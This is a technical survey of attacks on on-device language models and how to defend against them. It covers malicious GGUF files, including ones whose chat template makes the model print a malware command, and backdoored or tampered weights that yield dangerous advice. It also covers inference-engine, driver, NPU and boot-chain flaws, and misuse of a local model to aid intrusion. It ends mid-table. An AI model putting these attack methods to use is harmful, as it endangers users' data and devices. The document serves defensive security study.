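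A developer can extend the app's signature to a downloaded model by storing the expected hash in the signed code and having the app check the file before loading it, much as MMGuard does. An attacker who removes the check has to sign the app again, and both Android's update rule and a server using attestation can detect this. The hash can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer calculated it, and in the Weight2Shell demonstration the hash matched on both machines.

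## Flaws in the inference software, drivers and AI chips

An attacker can exploit bugs in the inference engine, drivers or chips to attack a language model on a phone without altering the model or the app. Each of these components accepts data from a less trusted source. The engine may read a model file made by a stranger, the driver takes requests from apps, and the chip reads and writes memory at addresses that software gives it. A missing check on this data can expose the user's text as well as the weights. Few of these flaws depend on the kind of model, so evidence from image networks applies to language models better here than it does for model theft.

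### How a model file can corrupt memory

The engine llama.cpp reads model files in the GGUF format. Each file starts with a header that lists the model's tensors (the tables of numbers that make up its layers) with the dimensions, number format and position of each. The weights come after the header. The engine uses the header to calculate how much memory to reserve and how many bytes to read. Llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which generally don't stop a program from reading or writing past the end of the memory it reserved.

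Suppose a header lists 1,073,741,825 numbers of 4 bytes each. They need 4,294,967,300 bytes, but a 32-bit counter only goes up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again from zero, so the program reserves just 4 bytes. It then copies in far more and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. If that includes the address of a function the program will call later, an attacker who wrote the file may be able to make the program run other code. A 64-bit counter has the same weakness with larger numbers. To prevent the error, the engine has to check that the multiplication didn't overflow and that the result fits the length of the file.

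OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an integer overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF parser that could make the engine read and write outside its reserved memory. The project has fixed the flaw.

A malformed file can also leak data without overwriting anything. Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, accepted files whose header listed a tensor as larger than the data in the file. When Ollama quantized such a model, it read past the end of the data and copied the memory there into the new model file. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), the leaked memory could include passwords for other services, system prompts and other users' conversations. An attacker could then make the server upload the new file to them. The flaw probably affected over 300,000 servers,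 but a laptop user who blocks outside connections is much less exposed, because the attacker has to connect to Ollama to send the file and retrieve the result.

Researchers have been finding such flaws in GGUF for years. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* records several that llama.cpp's developers learned of on 23 January 2024 and patched six days later. hack.lu's *Lethal Language Models* describes a talk by a researcher who tried to break into Ollama for the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2025. He missed the contest but later used a bug that flips individual bits to run arbitrary code.

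### The ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera presented ten vulnerabilities in the inference engine llama.cpp. Their *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (2026) examines three places where the engine receives data from outside: the header of the model file, the code that connects the engine to Android apps, and its bundled web server.

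One of the ten is an unchecked multiplication, like the one in the example above, when the engine reserves space for a batch of tokens. Another involves the KV cache, which an app can save between sessions. A malformed saved copy can overflow memory when the engine restores it. If another program could have written a saved session, developers should therefore distrust it as much as a model file.

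The two cases that Tokarev and Itach describe in most detail are timing errors, known as use-after-free flaws, and neither requires a malformed file. In an Android app, one thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others) generates text while another handles the screen. If the user closes the chat at the wrong moment, the screen thread releases the session's memory while the text thread is still using it. An attacker who gets their own data into the released memory can then control what the text thread does next.

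The researchers used this flaw to run code with the app's permissions. Android's restrictions prevented them from opening a command shell, but their code could read the app's private files and stored credentials. The sandbox should still keep their code away from other apps. The vulnerable code came from llama.cpp's official Android sample, which developers had copied into dozens of projects.

An attacker would have to influence the app's inputs, cause the session to close at the right moment, and get around Android's practice of placing code at random addresses. One method the researchers suggest for finding those addresses requires code already running inside the app, such as a malicious advertising library. They also demonstrated the attack using a function that measures the engine's speed, which gave them more time than ordinary text generation would. The result is good evidence that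 a hostile component inside an app can take over the rest of it, but weaker evidence that a hostile document could.

llama.cpp had already replaced the vulnerable Android code on 17 December 2025, three weeks before the researchers submitted their reports on it, and closed the reports the same day. Apps that copied the old version remain vulnerable until their developers replace it. The new version makes calls from the app's Kotlin code wait their turn, but other native code in the same app can still interfere, so Tokarev and Itach consider the flaw only partly fixed.

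The web server has a similar problem. An optional setting unloads the model after a period without requests, and a request that arrives just before the model unloads can end up using released memory. In about one attempt in 100, the researchers controlled an address from which the server read, but they did not go on to run their own code. This flaw mostly affects shared computers and laptops, because phone apps usually call the engine directly instead of through a web server.

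Tokarev and Itach first reported a llama.cpp flaw in July 2025. The project closed several of their reports without a fix, and MITRE, which oversees the public numbering of vulnerabilities, did not assign numbers. The company VulnCheck assigned ten in May 2026. The researchers present the Android flaw with these ten, but its number is not part of that set. Five of the ten still had no fix when the researchers checked again on 1 June, so they published their own patches.

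New flaws have appeared since. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes one from November in a llama.cpp server that runs calculations for another computer. The table compares the main flaws on the standard 0-to-10 severity scale.

| Flaw | What triggers it | Severity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, model-file parser | A model file that causes an integer overflow | 8.9 | Fixed in 2025 |
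| Ollama, quantization | A model file with less data than its header gives | 9.1 | Fixed in version 0.17.1 |
| llama.cpp, web server (two entries) | A request that arrives as the model unloads | 9.2 | Not fixed by 1 June 2026 |
| llama.cpp, Android sample | A session that closes while still in use | 7.3 | Partly fixed in December 2025 |
| llama.cpp, remote-calculation server | A network message | 9.3 | Fixed in build b12658 |

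These scores are a poor guide to the risk on a phone. The Android flaw has the lowest score but is the only one in the table that researchers demonstrated in the code of a phone app. The flaws affect only apps and programs that contain the affected engine. Google and Apple run their built-in models with their own software, which can also have loading errors, such as the crash that Agyemang and colleagues found with Apple's hand-gesture model.

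Attackers can use malicious model files without exploiting a memory flaw. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned almost 3.3 million public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the engine worked as its developers intended. The attacker hid a Windows remote-control program after the last tensor in the file, and later changed the file's chat template, the text that the engine wraps around every prompt, so that the model would print a command to unpack the program.

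The victim count in the title includes every download, but downloading the file doesn't run the hidden Windows program, which would not run on a phone anyway. The finding is still relevant to the parser flaws because it shows that attackers publish harmful GGUF files and people download them. Besides checking the file's hash, an Android app can limit the damage by loading the model in a separate process with almost no permissions.

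### Why apps can reach the drivers

Copying a 1.5 GB model between the app and the chip for every token would be too slow, so the driver gives the GPU or NPU direct access to the memory that holds the model. Games and video apps need similar access, so Android can't reserve the GPU for a few trusted programs.

A GPU driver has two parts. The user-mode part runs inside the app and prepares commands for the GPU. The kernel-mode part runs in the kernel, gives the GPU access to memory and shares the GPU between apps. An app communicates with the kernel-mode part through ioctls, which are numbered requests that carry data for the driver to interpret.

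If the kernel-mode driver fails to check that data properly, an app may be able to make it write to the wrong address. Because the driver has the kernel's privileges, an attacker can use such a write to change the kernel's records and give the app root access, which exposes every other app's prompts and weights. In principle, an attacker could use a model file to exploit an engine flaw and get into an app, then exploit a driver flaw to escape the sandbox. But an installed malicious app can attack the driver directly, whether or not the phone has a language model.

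Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) reports that most exploits of Android kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU. Google worked with Arm, which designs the Mali GPUs, to reduce the number of requests that apps can make. About 45% of Android devices use the Mali driver.

The companies divided the driver's ioctls (requests that software sends to the driver) into those that apps need for normal operation, those that developers use to measure performance, and those that are obsolete or meant only for debugging the GPU. Android's access-control system, SELinux, can then block an unnecessary request before it reaches the driver. Ordinary apps can still make the requests they need, but the performance-measurement requests work only from a developer's command shell or for apps marked as debuggable.

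Google introduced the measuring restrictions gradually to avoid breaking genuine apps. It first applied them to selected system apps and recorded what they would have blocked, then made them the default for all apps. Rooted devices and apps that need permanent access are exempt. The rule for obsolete and debugging requests depends on the Android version an app targets, so older apps keep working. A malicious app that targets an older version may get the same allowance.

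This protection works even against undiscovered bugs, as long as they are in the blocked requests. It doesn't protect against bugs in the requests that ordinary apps need, and Google doesn't say how many past exploits it would have stopped. The list of requests is specific to the Mali driver. Google has built a general version of the SELinux rule, but makers of phones with other GPUs have to supply their own lists.

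A driver flaw can also threaten a model without giving the attacker full control of the kernel. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-58410* (2025) describes a GPU flaw that let an ordinary program write to memory shared with it as read-only. If a system service shared a model's weights with apps as read-only memory, a malicious app could use such a flaw to alter them while the model was running. Checking the hash of the stored file would not reveal the change.

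### Flaws in phone NPUs

NPU drivers raise the same problems, with the added complication that the NPU often contains a small processor with its own firmware. In the 2023 conference talk *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms*, Zhang, Wu and other Baidu security researchers examined the NPUs in Samsung, Apple and Qualcomm chips. Attackers had already exploited one of the Samsung flaws they describe, CVE-2022-22265, in which the driver freed the same memory twice.

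Another Samsung flaw shows why it is hard to check a request that passes through several layers. In 2021, researchers found that the NPU's firmware used numbers from an app's request without checking that they were in range. Samsung added checks in both the kernel driver and the firmware. But in one place the kernel checked a number and left it in shared memory for the firmware to use, so the number could change after the check.

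Suppose the number selects one of ten entries, 0 to 9. The app asks for entry 3, and the kernel confirms that this is valid. Before the firmware reads the number, another thread in the app changes it to 5,000. The firmware then accesses memory far outside the list. The driver can prevent this by copying the number to memory that the app cannot change, checking the copy, and having the firmware use that copy.

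Zhang and colleagues exploited this flaw, CVE-2023-42483, to write to addresses they chose in the firmware's memory. They could then run their own code on the NPU's control processor. This was easier than attacking a modern operating system because the firmware always loaded at the same addresses and the processor would run code stored in data memory. The researchers found more flaws of the same type in Samsung's firmware.

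They also list five flaws in the software for Apple's Neural Engine, the NPU in its chips. In one, the software used a number to select a model's weight file without checking that the number was in range, an error much like those in GGUF parsers. The researchers found another flaw while studying Apple's fix for this one. On phones with Qualcomm's chips, untrusted apps could send requests directly to the NPU driver.

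All these flaws date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show that a fully updated phone is vulnerable now. At that time, NPUs in phones mainly ran image and speech networks. But the flaws are in how memory and requests are handled, and a driver for language models must handle both too.

Samsung's driver also loaded the NPU firmware without checking a signature. To replace the firmware, an attacker would usually need control of the kernel, which would already let them read the memory of ordinary apps. Unsigned firmware matters more if the phone relies on the chip to keep a model secret from the kernel. *FAARM* (2025) proposes a defence for Mali GPUs in which code at the processor's highest privilege level checks the firmware before the GPU can use it, then prevents the kernel from changing it. Verification took less than 2 milliseconds, but the prototype only emulated the process in software,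 so its speed on a real phone is unknown.

### "Speed Kills" and the confused deputy

If an accelerator (an NPU or similar chip) has access to more memory than the app that uses it, the accelerator can become a confused deputy, a privileged component that an unprivileged program tricks into acting on its behalf. An attacker may then not need to corrupt the driver or firmware.

The processor keeps separate page tables for each app, which list the pages of memory the app may use. Suppose a malicious app may use pages 100 to 199 and a messaging app may use pages 500 to 599. If the malicious app tries to read page 500, the processor blocks it. But if the accelerator can reach both areas and has no record of which app sent a command, the malicious app can send a command that takes page 500 as input and writes the result to page 150. The app then has data derived from the messages in its own memory.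 If it swapped the two pages in the command, it could alter the messages.

Danduri, in slides also titled *Speed Kills* for an earlier talk, explains why designers built accelerators this way. Sending every command through the kernel takes time, so they let apps prepare commands in memory shared by the app, the kernel and the accelerator. They also made large regions of memory available to the accelerator in advance. In the design he describes, all apps share one set of page tables on the NPU, and the NPU has no record of which app a command belongs to. Blocking access to the kernel's memory would therefore still leave apps exposed to one another.

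The slides use software from the chip maker NXP and an image classifier as their example. The attack works through the memory addresses in the commands, so a language model on the same accelerator would be no safer. Its KV cache and weights would be particularly useful targets because they stay in memory throughout a conversation.

*Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) extended this work to accelerators from seven companies: Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. Because each accelerator has its own commands and drivers, the researchers built DeputyHunt, a tool that uses a language model to help work out how an accelerator handles memory. It combines analysis of the accelerator's software with observations of it running. The researchers used the results to determine whether an app could misuse the accelerator.

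The attack was feasible on six of the seven. Danduri and Machiry estimate that the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and 100 million devices. The companies acknowledged the findings, which are tracked as CVE-2025-66425.

The number of phones among those devices is probably much smaller. Of the seven companies, only Google is a significant maker of accelerators for current phones, with the Tensor chips in its Pixels. It also makes accelerators for small computer boards, so its inclusion doesn't establish that Pixels are vulnerable. The other six mainly supply chips for other equipment, such as cameras, cars, industrial machines and servers, although Rockchip's also appear in tablets. The study did not include Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung or MediaTek, which supply the NPUs in most phones. It shows that the design error is common among accelerators, but gives no rate for phones.

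Danduri's slides suggest two fixes. The kernel driver could check every address in a command before sending it to the accelerator, but the driver would need to parse the command format, which some companies keep secret. Alternatively, the accelerator could check with the main processor that the app is allowed to use a region of memory before reading or writing there.

The 2026 paper proposes checking access on demand and reports a slowdown of about 15% in a simulator. If the same slowdown applied to text generation, a model that produces 20 tokens per second would produce about 17. But the slowdown varies widely between tasks. A benchmark site lists Danduri and Machiry's results as 0.56% for a matrix multiplication and 47.46% for MobileNetV2, a small image network. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which is encouraging, but they also move far more data than either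 test. Only a test with a language model on a real accelerator would show the actual slowdown.

Many chips already contain an IOMMU, which could help by limiting the memory that a GPU or NPU can reach. Its protection depends on how the driver configures it. If the driver gives the NPU one large region for all apps, the IOMMU will allow the accesses that the attack needs.

### LeftoverLocals

GPUs have small areas of fast memory, called local memory, where a program keeps the values it is working on. In January 2024, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in which some GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there. An app could exploit this without making a driver or chip access the wrong memory, which the attacks above require.

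The researchers demonstrated the flaw on a desktop computer with an AMD graphics card. One program ran a language model with 7 billion weights in llama.cpp, while a second repeatedly copied whatever remained in local memory. The second program collected about 181 MB per question, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy.

To recover text from the leftover values, the attacker had to pick out the numbers that entered the model's last layer, then use that layer's weights to calculate which token the model had produced. This was possible because the model's weights were public. Secret weights would have made that calculation harder, although the leftover data can include parts of the weights too.

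Trail of Bits found the flaw in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google confirmed it in some Imagination Technologies GPUs. Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination all supply GPUs for phones or tablets. Arm and NVIDIA said their GPUs were not affected.

By the time the flaw was disclosed, Apple had fixed it in its A17 and M3 chips. A third-generation iPad Air no longer leaked data, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still did. Qualcomm had released a firmware fix for some devices, and Imagination had included one in its December 2023 driver release. AMD planned to add an optional protection later in 2024. New phones are therefore mostly unaffected, but an older Android phone is protected only if its maker passed on the fix.

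App developers can also reduce the risk by making their GPU programs overwrite local memory before finishing. This protects only the programs they change, and the compiler may remove the overwrite because it doesn't affect the result. Clearing the memory in the driver or firmware is more reliable because it covers every app. Designs that share an NPU between ordinary apps and the secure world have to clear its on-chip memory to avoid the same risk.

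## Compromised boot firmware, secure-world software and manufacturing

Driver flaws let an attacker take over a phone that has started up normally. An attacker can also get in earlier, through the firmware that starts the phone, secure-world software, or the factory. The evidence in this section comes from attacks on whole phones and applies to language models mainly by inference.

### The start-up chain

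On an Android phone with a MediaTek chip, the main stages of verified boot are:

1. The boot ROM, which the factory fixes in the silicon, runs as soon as the phone has power. It copies the next program, the preloader, from flash storage into memory and checks its signature.
2. The preloader sets up the main memory, then loads and checks the secure world's software and the main bootloader.
3. The bootloader checks the Android kernel and a signed description of the system partitions, the read-only areas that hold Android itself.
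4. The kernel checks the system files as it reads them.

Hashing several gigabytes at every start would take too long, so the last step uses a tree of hashes. A 4 GiB partition has 1,048,576 blocks of 4 KiB. The phone maker hashes each block and packs the 32-byte hashes, 128 to a block, into 8,192 new blocks. Repeating this gives 64 blocks, then one, and the maker signs the hash of that last block. To read part of a file, the kernel hashes only the block it needs and the three above it. If someone has changed a single weight in a model on this partition, the hashes don't match and the read fails.

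The tree doesn't cover a model that the phone downloads later, such as Gemini Nano, so other software has to check it.

Each check is only as trustworthy as the program that performs it. If an attacker gets an altered preloader past the boot ROM, that preloader can accept an altered bootloader, which can accept an altered kernel. The kernel's own checks then can't be trusted, because the attacker can change them. The early stages also have the most privileges. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) explains that the boot ROM runs at the highest of ARM's privilege levels, while Android and its apps run at the two lowest.

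A phone maker can replace a faulty preloader or bootloader with an update, but nobody can change a boot ROM after manufacture. The best-known boot ROM flaw, checkm8, affects iPhones up to the iPhone X. None of those phones can run Apple's built-in language model, so the move to newer hardware has removed this risk to the model.

### Qualcomm's recovery mode

Phones need a way to accept new software when they can't start. Qualcomm chips have Emergency Download Mode for this. A repair centre connects the phone to a computer by USB, and the computer sends a signed repair program in pieces, using a protocol called Sahara. The phone then runs the program. Sahara is part of the boot ROM, so it works before the operating system's protections are running.

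Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) describes an error in the boot ROM's checks that lets an attacker write any data to any address in the phone's memory. Such a write can defeat a signature check without a forged signature. For example, the attacker can replace the return address, which tells the processor where to continue after the check, with the address of their own code.

The flaw, CVE-2026-25262, affects every version of seven chip series: MDM9x07, MDM9x45, MDM9x65, MSM8909, MSM8916, MSM8952 and SDX50. Kaspersky ICS CERT's technical advisory, *KLCERT-25-012* (2026), says an attacker needs physical access and rates the attack's complexity as high. Kaspersky's general account says a few minutes with a cable are enough. Both can be true, since an exploit that is hard to develop may be quick to use. Kaspersky suggests that attackers are likely to get access at repair shops and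 customs checkpoints, or through dishonest employees.

Of the affected chips, only the three MSM series are phone processors, and they are about a decade old. The rest are modem chips, which manufacturers use in cars, payment terminals and industrial equipment. Phones with the affected processors typically had 1 to 3 GB of memory, which leaves little room for a language model. The flaw therefore matters little for language models unless newer chips share it. Kaspersky says other Qualcomm chips may be affected but doesn't name any.

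Qualcomm acknowledged the flaw in April 2025, a month after Kaspersky reported it, and included it in its May 2026 security bulletin. Qualcomm can't repair existing chips but has promised that future ones won't have the flaw.

Kaspersky warns that someone could plant a deeply hidden backdoor during a repair. The malicious code could read the user's files and passwords and use the microphone and camera. Kaspersky's researchers could not confirm that the code would survive in permanent storage, and they expect that cutting the power completely, for example by letting the battery run flat, would most likely remove it.

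### Keys from a switched-off MediaTek phone

In March 2026, Ledger, which sells cryptocurrency hardware wallets, disclosed a flaw that affects much newer phones. Mitchell (2026), in *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto*, reports that Ledger's researchers connected a switched-off Nothing CMF Phone 1 to a laptop by USB and broke through its basic protections within 45 seconds, without starting Android. They then recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the recovery phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets.

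Android encrypts stored files with keys that depend partly on the user's PIN and partly on secrets inside the phone. Quarkslab's *Android data encryption in depth* explains that the phone first passes the PIN through scrypt, a deliberately slow calculation. Gatekeeper, a program in the trusted execution environment (TEE), then signs the result with a key that never leaves the TEE. A thief who copies the encrypted storage can't test PINs on another computer without that key, and the phone limits the number of guesses.

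Ledger's attack removes this limit by taking the phone's root keys before the operating system loads. If a computer could test 1,000 PINs per second, it would need at most 10 seconds for a four-digit PIN and 17 minutes for a six-digit one. A random password of ten letters and digits would take millions of years at that speed, so a long password should still protect files whose keys depend on it.

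The reports disagree about which phones are at risk. TechRadar's *Smartphones were never designed to be vaults* links the flaw to MediaTek phones that use Trustonic's TEE, which it says account for about a quarter of Android phones. In Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*, Trustonic says that the same version of its software has no such problem on other companies' chips. It adds that not all MediaTek chips use its software, so the flaw could extend to phones with other TEEs.

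MediaTek (2026) supports Trustonic's account by placing the error in the preloader, where faulty logic can reveal the device's unique identifiers. It lists 35 affected chips. According to Mitchell, the security software on these phones may rely on a secret starting value, or seed, from MediaTek's start-up code. If so, anyone who obtains the seed could derive the same keys, even if the TEE's own software has no error.

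MediaTek lists the flaw as CVE-2026-20435 in its bulletin, although several news reports give CVE-2025-20435. MediaTek sent a fix to phone makers on 5 January 2026, eight weeks before it published the bulletin, and knew of no attacks using the flaw. Each maker still has to build the fix into an update for each phone.

The severity score understates what an attacker gains. Tenable's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) rates the flaw 4.6 out of 10, mainly because the attacker needs physical access to the phone, which a thief already has. It also lists no effect on integrity, since the flaw itself only allows reading.

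The list of chips includes the MT6989 (sold as the Dimensity 9300), a flagship processor designed to run language models. On such a phone, the attack could expose downloaded model files and saved conversations. It couldn't recover the KV cache, because that is lost when the phone is switched off. But an attacker who has the PIN can start the phone, unlock it and use its apps as the owner would.

### An owner with laboratory equipment

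A developer who wants to hide a model from the phone's owner has to consider attacks that involve opening the case. Ledger's researchers attacked the boot ROM of MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 (MT6878) with electromagnetic pulses. A coil close to the chip produces a brief magnetic field, which can make the processor skip an instruction. If that instruction is part of a security check, the check may have no effect.

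When the boot ROM can't find a valid preloader, it accepts commands to read and write memory, but only at a few permitted addresses. A badly timed pulse during a read command unexpectedly made the phone send out the whole boot ROM and the memory it was using. The researchers used this data to find where the boot ROM stored its return address. They then used a pulse to bypass the check on the write command, overwrote the return address and ran their own code at the highest privilege level.

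Each attempt took about a second and succeeded between 0.1% and 1% of the time, so an attacker would need between 100 seconds and 17 minutes on average. Finding the right position and timing took the researchers from February to early May 2025, but someone repeating the attack would benefit from that work.

MediaTek replied that such attacks are out of scope for consumer products, and that it doesn't specifically harden its chips for those products against them. That may be reasonable for protecting an ordinary user's messages, but it is a serious limitation for a developer who wants to keep valuable weights secret.

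### Flaws in the secure world itself

Quarkslab's *Attacking the Samsung Galaxy A Boot Chain* describes how four chained bugs let an attacker move from the bootloader into the secure world on a Samsung Galaxy A225F, which has a MediaTek chip. The researchers ran code in the bootloader over USB, gained root access to Android, and read a key from the secure world's memory. The root access survived a restart, so they could control Android without reconnecting the cable.

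The method for reading secure memory ran out of address mappings after 8 MB. That is more than enough for encryption keys, but copying a 1.5 GB model would take nearly 200 rounds. Quarkslab did not attempt this, and phones don't normally keep language models in secure memory.

Some phones keep their most sensitive keys in a separate secure processor, which Android calls StrongBox. It is a smaller target than a TEE that shares the main processor, but its software can still contain errors. In 2026 Qualcomm disclosed a missing bounds check in its version and rated the flaw, CVE-2026-25276, critical. Lutra Security's vulnerability guide lists flagship chips from the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 to the 8 Elite Gen 5 among those affected, and chips of this kind run language models. An attacker needs only limited access to software on the phone and does not have to connect a cable. Qualcomm found the flaw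 internally and notified phone makers on 6 April 2026. Its bulletin shows that memory corruption is possible but not that anyone has extracted a key.

### Malware installed before sale

Verified boot confirms that the phone runs the software its maker signed. If that software already contains malware, every check passes.

Phone makers often buy features such as face unlock from other companies. In 2019, Google explained how Triada, a family of Android malware, had entered phones through such a supplier. The phone maker sent its complete system image to the supplier, which added the feature and returned the image with malware inside. The maker then installed the image on new phones. Counterfeit phones provide a simpler route because the seller controls the software from the start. Kaspersky reported in April 2025 that more than 2,600 people, mostly in Russia, had encountered a new version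 of Triada found in the system software of counterfeit phones.

Triada's position in the system matters more than the number of victims. It runs inside Zygote, the parent process that Android copies to start each app, so it is copied into every app and gets that app's permissions. It can read what the user types into a chat app without breaking the sandbox, because it runs in the app's own process.

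BADBOX 2.0 is a much larger operation. HUMAN Security, a company that investigates online fraud, reported over a million infected devices in March 2025, and Google put the number above 10 million when it sued the operators that July. Some devices had the malware when they left the factory, and others downloaded it the first time they started. The operators used the devices mainly to commit advertising fraud and route other people's internet traffic. Most were cheap television boxes, tablets and projectors running versions of Android that Google had not certified, so the total is little evidence of how many phones are infected.

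In February 2026, Kaspersky described Keenadu, a backdoor preinstalled in the firmware of several brands of Android tablet. Kaspersky had detected it on more than 13,000 devices. Keenadu copied itself into every app through Zygote, and the infected firmware carried valid signatures.

A factory reset normally erases the user's data but not the system partitions, so it doesn't remove malware in those partitions. To remove it, the owner needs clean firmware from the maker, which may not exist for a counterfeit or abandoned device.

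### What an attacker could do to the model

The table sets out what each kind of control should allow, assuming that the language model runs in the normal world as usual.

| Attacker's position | Read weights | Read prompts | Change weights | Use the phone's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app | Its own model only | Text given to that app | Its own copy only | Yes, through the normal interface |
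| Malware copied into every app | Models in those apps' storage or memory | Text in those apps | Models those apps can write to | Yes, with the apps' permissions |
| Kernel | Any model the system can read | All text being processed | Downloaded files and loaded weights | Yes |
| Secure world | Also any model in the TEE | Also text in the TEE | Also loaded weights in the TEE | Yes |
| Boot ROM or early firmware | As for the secure world | As for the secure world | Built-in models too, and lastingly if the attacker can keep control after a restart | Yes |
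| Storage keys and PIN of a switched-off phone | Stored model files | Saved conversations | Not demonstrated | After unlocking the phone |

Most of these entries are inferences from how phones divide privileges. Researchers have demonstrated the underlying access: Ledger decrypted a phone's storage, Quarkslab took a key from the secure world, and Agyemang and colleagues used root access to change small models on a virtual iPhone. However, no firmware attack aimed at a phone's language model is publicly known. The documented uses of preinstalled malware are theft, fraud and renting out the victim's connection.

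As with repackaged apps, criminals who can already read the user's text have little reason to alter the weights. Using the model would be more practical. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) showed that an intruder with ordinary user access to a desktop computer could use Chrome's built-in Gemini Nano to search for credentials and help carry out an attack without contacting an outside AI service.

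The closest demonstration of weight tampering from below the operating system took place on data-centre hardware. According to an October 2026 CNN report carried by Scripps News, the security company Eclypsium changed a model's weights in the memory of an NVIDIA computing platform. One altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Another greatly raised its estimate of the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The change took less than a minute, and the user would not have noticed it.

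Eclypsium's attack generally requires network access to a data processing unit, a chip that helps run servers, or to the small computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. NVIDIA said that strong memory protection blocks the attack and that the industry already knew of the scenarios. Two outside experts found the results credible. Phones have neither a data processing unit nor a remote-management computer, so the attack doesn't apply to them directly.

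### Hardware roots of trust and attestation

A hardware root of trust, such as the boot ROM and the keys built into the chip, is the part of the device that everything else relies on. It makes remote attacks on the start-up chain much harder, because malware that gains root access still can't produce the maker's signature. Exploiting either the Qualcomm or the MediaTek boot flaw requires physical access to the phone. A separate secure processor adds protection for keys, but not for a language model, which is far too large to run inside it.

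Ledger concludes that people should keep secrets in secure elements, which are chips built and tested to resist physical attack. The company sells devices based on these chips, so it has a commercial interest in that advice, but its experiments support the advice for small secrets.

Device attestation lets a remote server rely on a phone's root of trust. The phone signs a statement about whether its bootloader is locked, which key verified the system and how recent its security update is. A developer's server could use this statement to withhold a model from phones that lack the MediaTek fix. But the secure world gets the start-up state from the boot software, so an attacker who controls an early boot stage may be able to supply false values. An attacker who extracts the signing key can forge the whole statement on another computer until Google revokes the key. Attestation also doesn't reveal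 malware in a system image that the phone's maker signed.

### How long phones receive updates

Only updates can fix flaws like the one in MediaTek's preloader, so the number of phones that stay exposed depends largely on how long and how quickly makers supply them. Since 20 June 2025, the EU's ecodesign rules for phones and tablets have required makers to provide free operating-system updates for at least five years after they stop selling a model, and to pass on security updates within four months. However, the duty applies to makers "if they provide" such updates, and some have read this as leaving them free to provide none. The four months also run from the release of an operating-system update, so a fix that a chip company sends privately to phone makers may not trigger the deadline.

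The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, closes part of this gap, but most of the act doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. MediaTek knew of no exploitation of its preloader flaw, so a similar discovery today would not by itself have to be reported.

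Neither law can make a boot ROM repairable. If a phone has the Qualcomm flaw that Kaspersky reported, five more years of updates would fix errors in the software that runs above the boot ROM but would not change the recovery mode.

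## Running the whole model in hardware-protected memory

A phone could hide a language model's weights from an intruder who controls the kernel by running the entire model in memory that the kernel can't read. Researchers have done this on development boards with models of up to 8 billion weights, with a modest slowdown. In October 2026 Google announced a step toward this for Android, but that step doesn't yet cover running the model.

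### How TrustZone divides a phone

TrustZone gives each processor core two states, one for the normal world and one for the secure world. A core changes state when software calls the secure monitor, a small program at the highest privilege level. The secure world has its own compact operating system, which runs programs called trusted applications.

Two hardware controllers keep the secure and normal worlds apart. The memory controller holds a list of secure regions and blocks normal-world access to them. The device controller determines which world can operate each block of the chip. An NPU assigned to the normal world can't read secure memory, so an attacker who has compromised the kernel can't use that NPU to copy what is stored there.

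The memory controller can protect only eight regions, each a single unbroken block, so phones fix the amount of secure memory at start-up. The amount is typically 10 to 32 MB, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A 4-bit model with 3 billion weights needs nearly 50 times the top of that range.

Permanently reserving gigabytes for the model would leave less memory for other apps. When Wu and colleagues reserved 8 GB on a 16 GB board, a database running in the normal world slowed by 43%. Claiming the memory only when the user sends a prompt avoids this slowdown but takes time, because free memory is scattered in small pieces and the kernel has to move other programs' data to clear an unbroken block.

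### How a protected virtual machine differs

A protected virtual machine stays in the normal world and relies on a hypervisor, a program with more privilege than the kernel. The hypervisor runs Android alongside one or more virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Android's standard hypervisor is pKVM. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*, pKVM keeps a virtual machine's data confidential even if Android itself is compromised.

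The hypervisor, pKVM, does this with a second set of page tables. The kernel's tables translate an app's address into one the kernel treats as physical, and the hypervisor's tables translate that into the real physical address. If page 500 belongs to a virtual machine, the hypervisor leaves it out of Android's second table, so no address the Android kernel uses can reach it. The protected pages can be anywhere in memory. Android can still take a page back, but the hypervisor wipes it first.

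Google's developers wanted an alternative to TrustZone partly because secure-world software has so much power. *Android Virtualization Framework* (Linux Plumbers Conference slides, 2022) calls it "too privileged and fragmented to use" for tasks such as machine learning. A virtual machine has no special access to the rest of the phone, so a flaw inside it does less damage. Google says pKVM has about a fiftieth as much code as the Linux kernel, and Moon and colleagues count 12,000 lines in the part that enforces isolation. That part still depends on TrustZone, because the secure world can read a protected virtual machine's memory on the chips they studied.

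The NPU is a problem here too. By default, pKVM assigns every device to Android, which leaves the virtual machine with only the CPU.

### Where the time goes

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, ran Llama-3-8B in TrustZone on a phone-like board without any special measures. The model, quantized to 8 bits and given a 512-token prompt, needed 8.4 GB of memory, including the KV cache and working space.

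| Step before the first word of output | Time |
|---|---|
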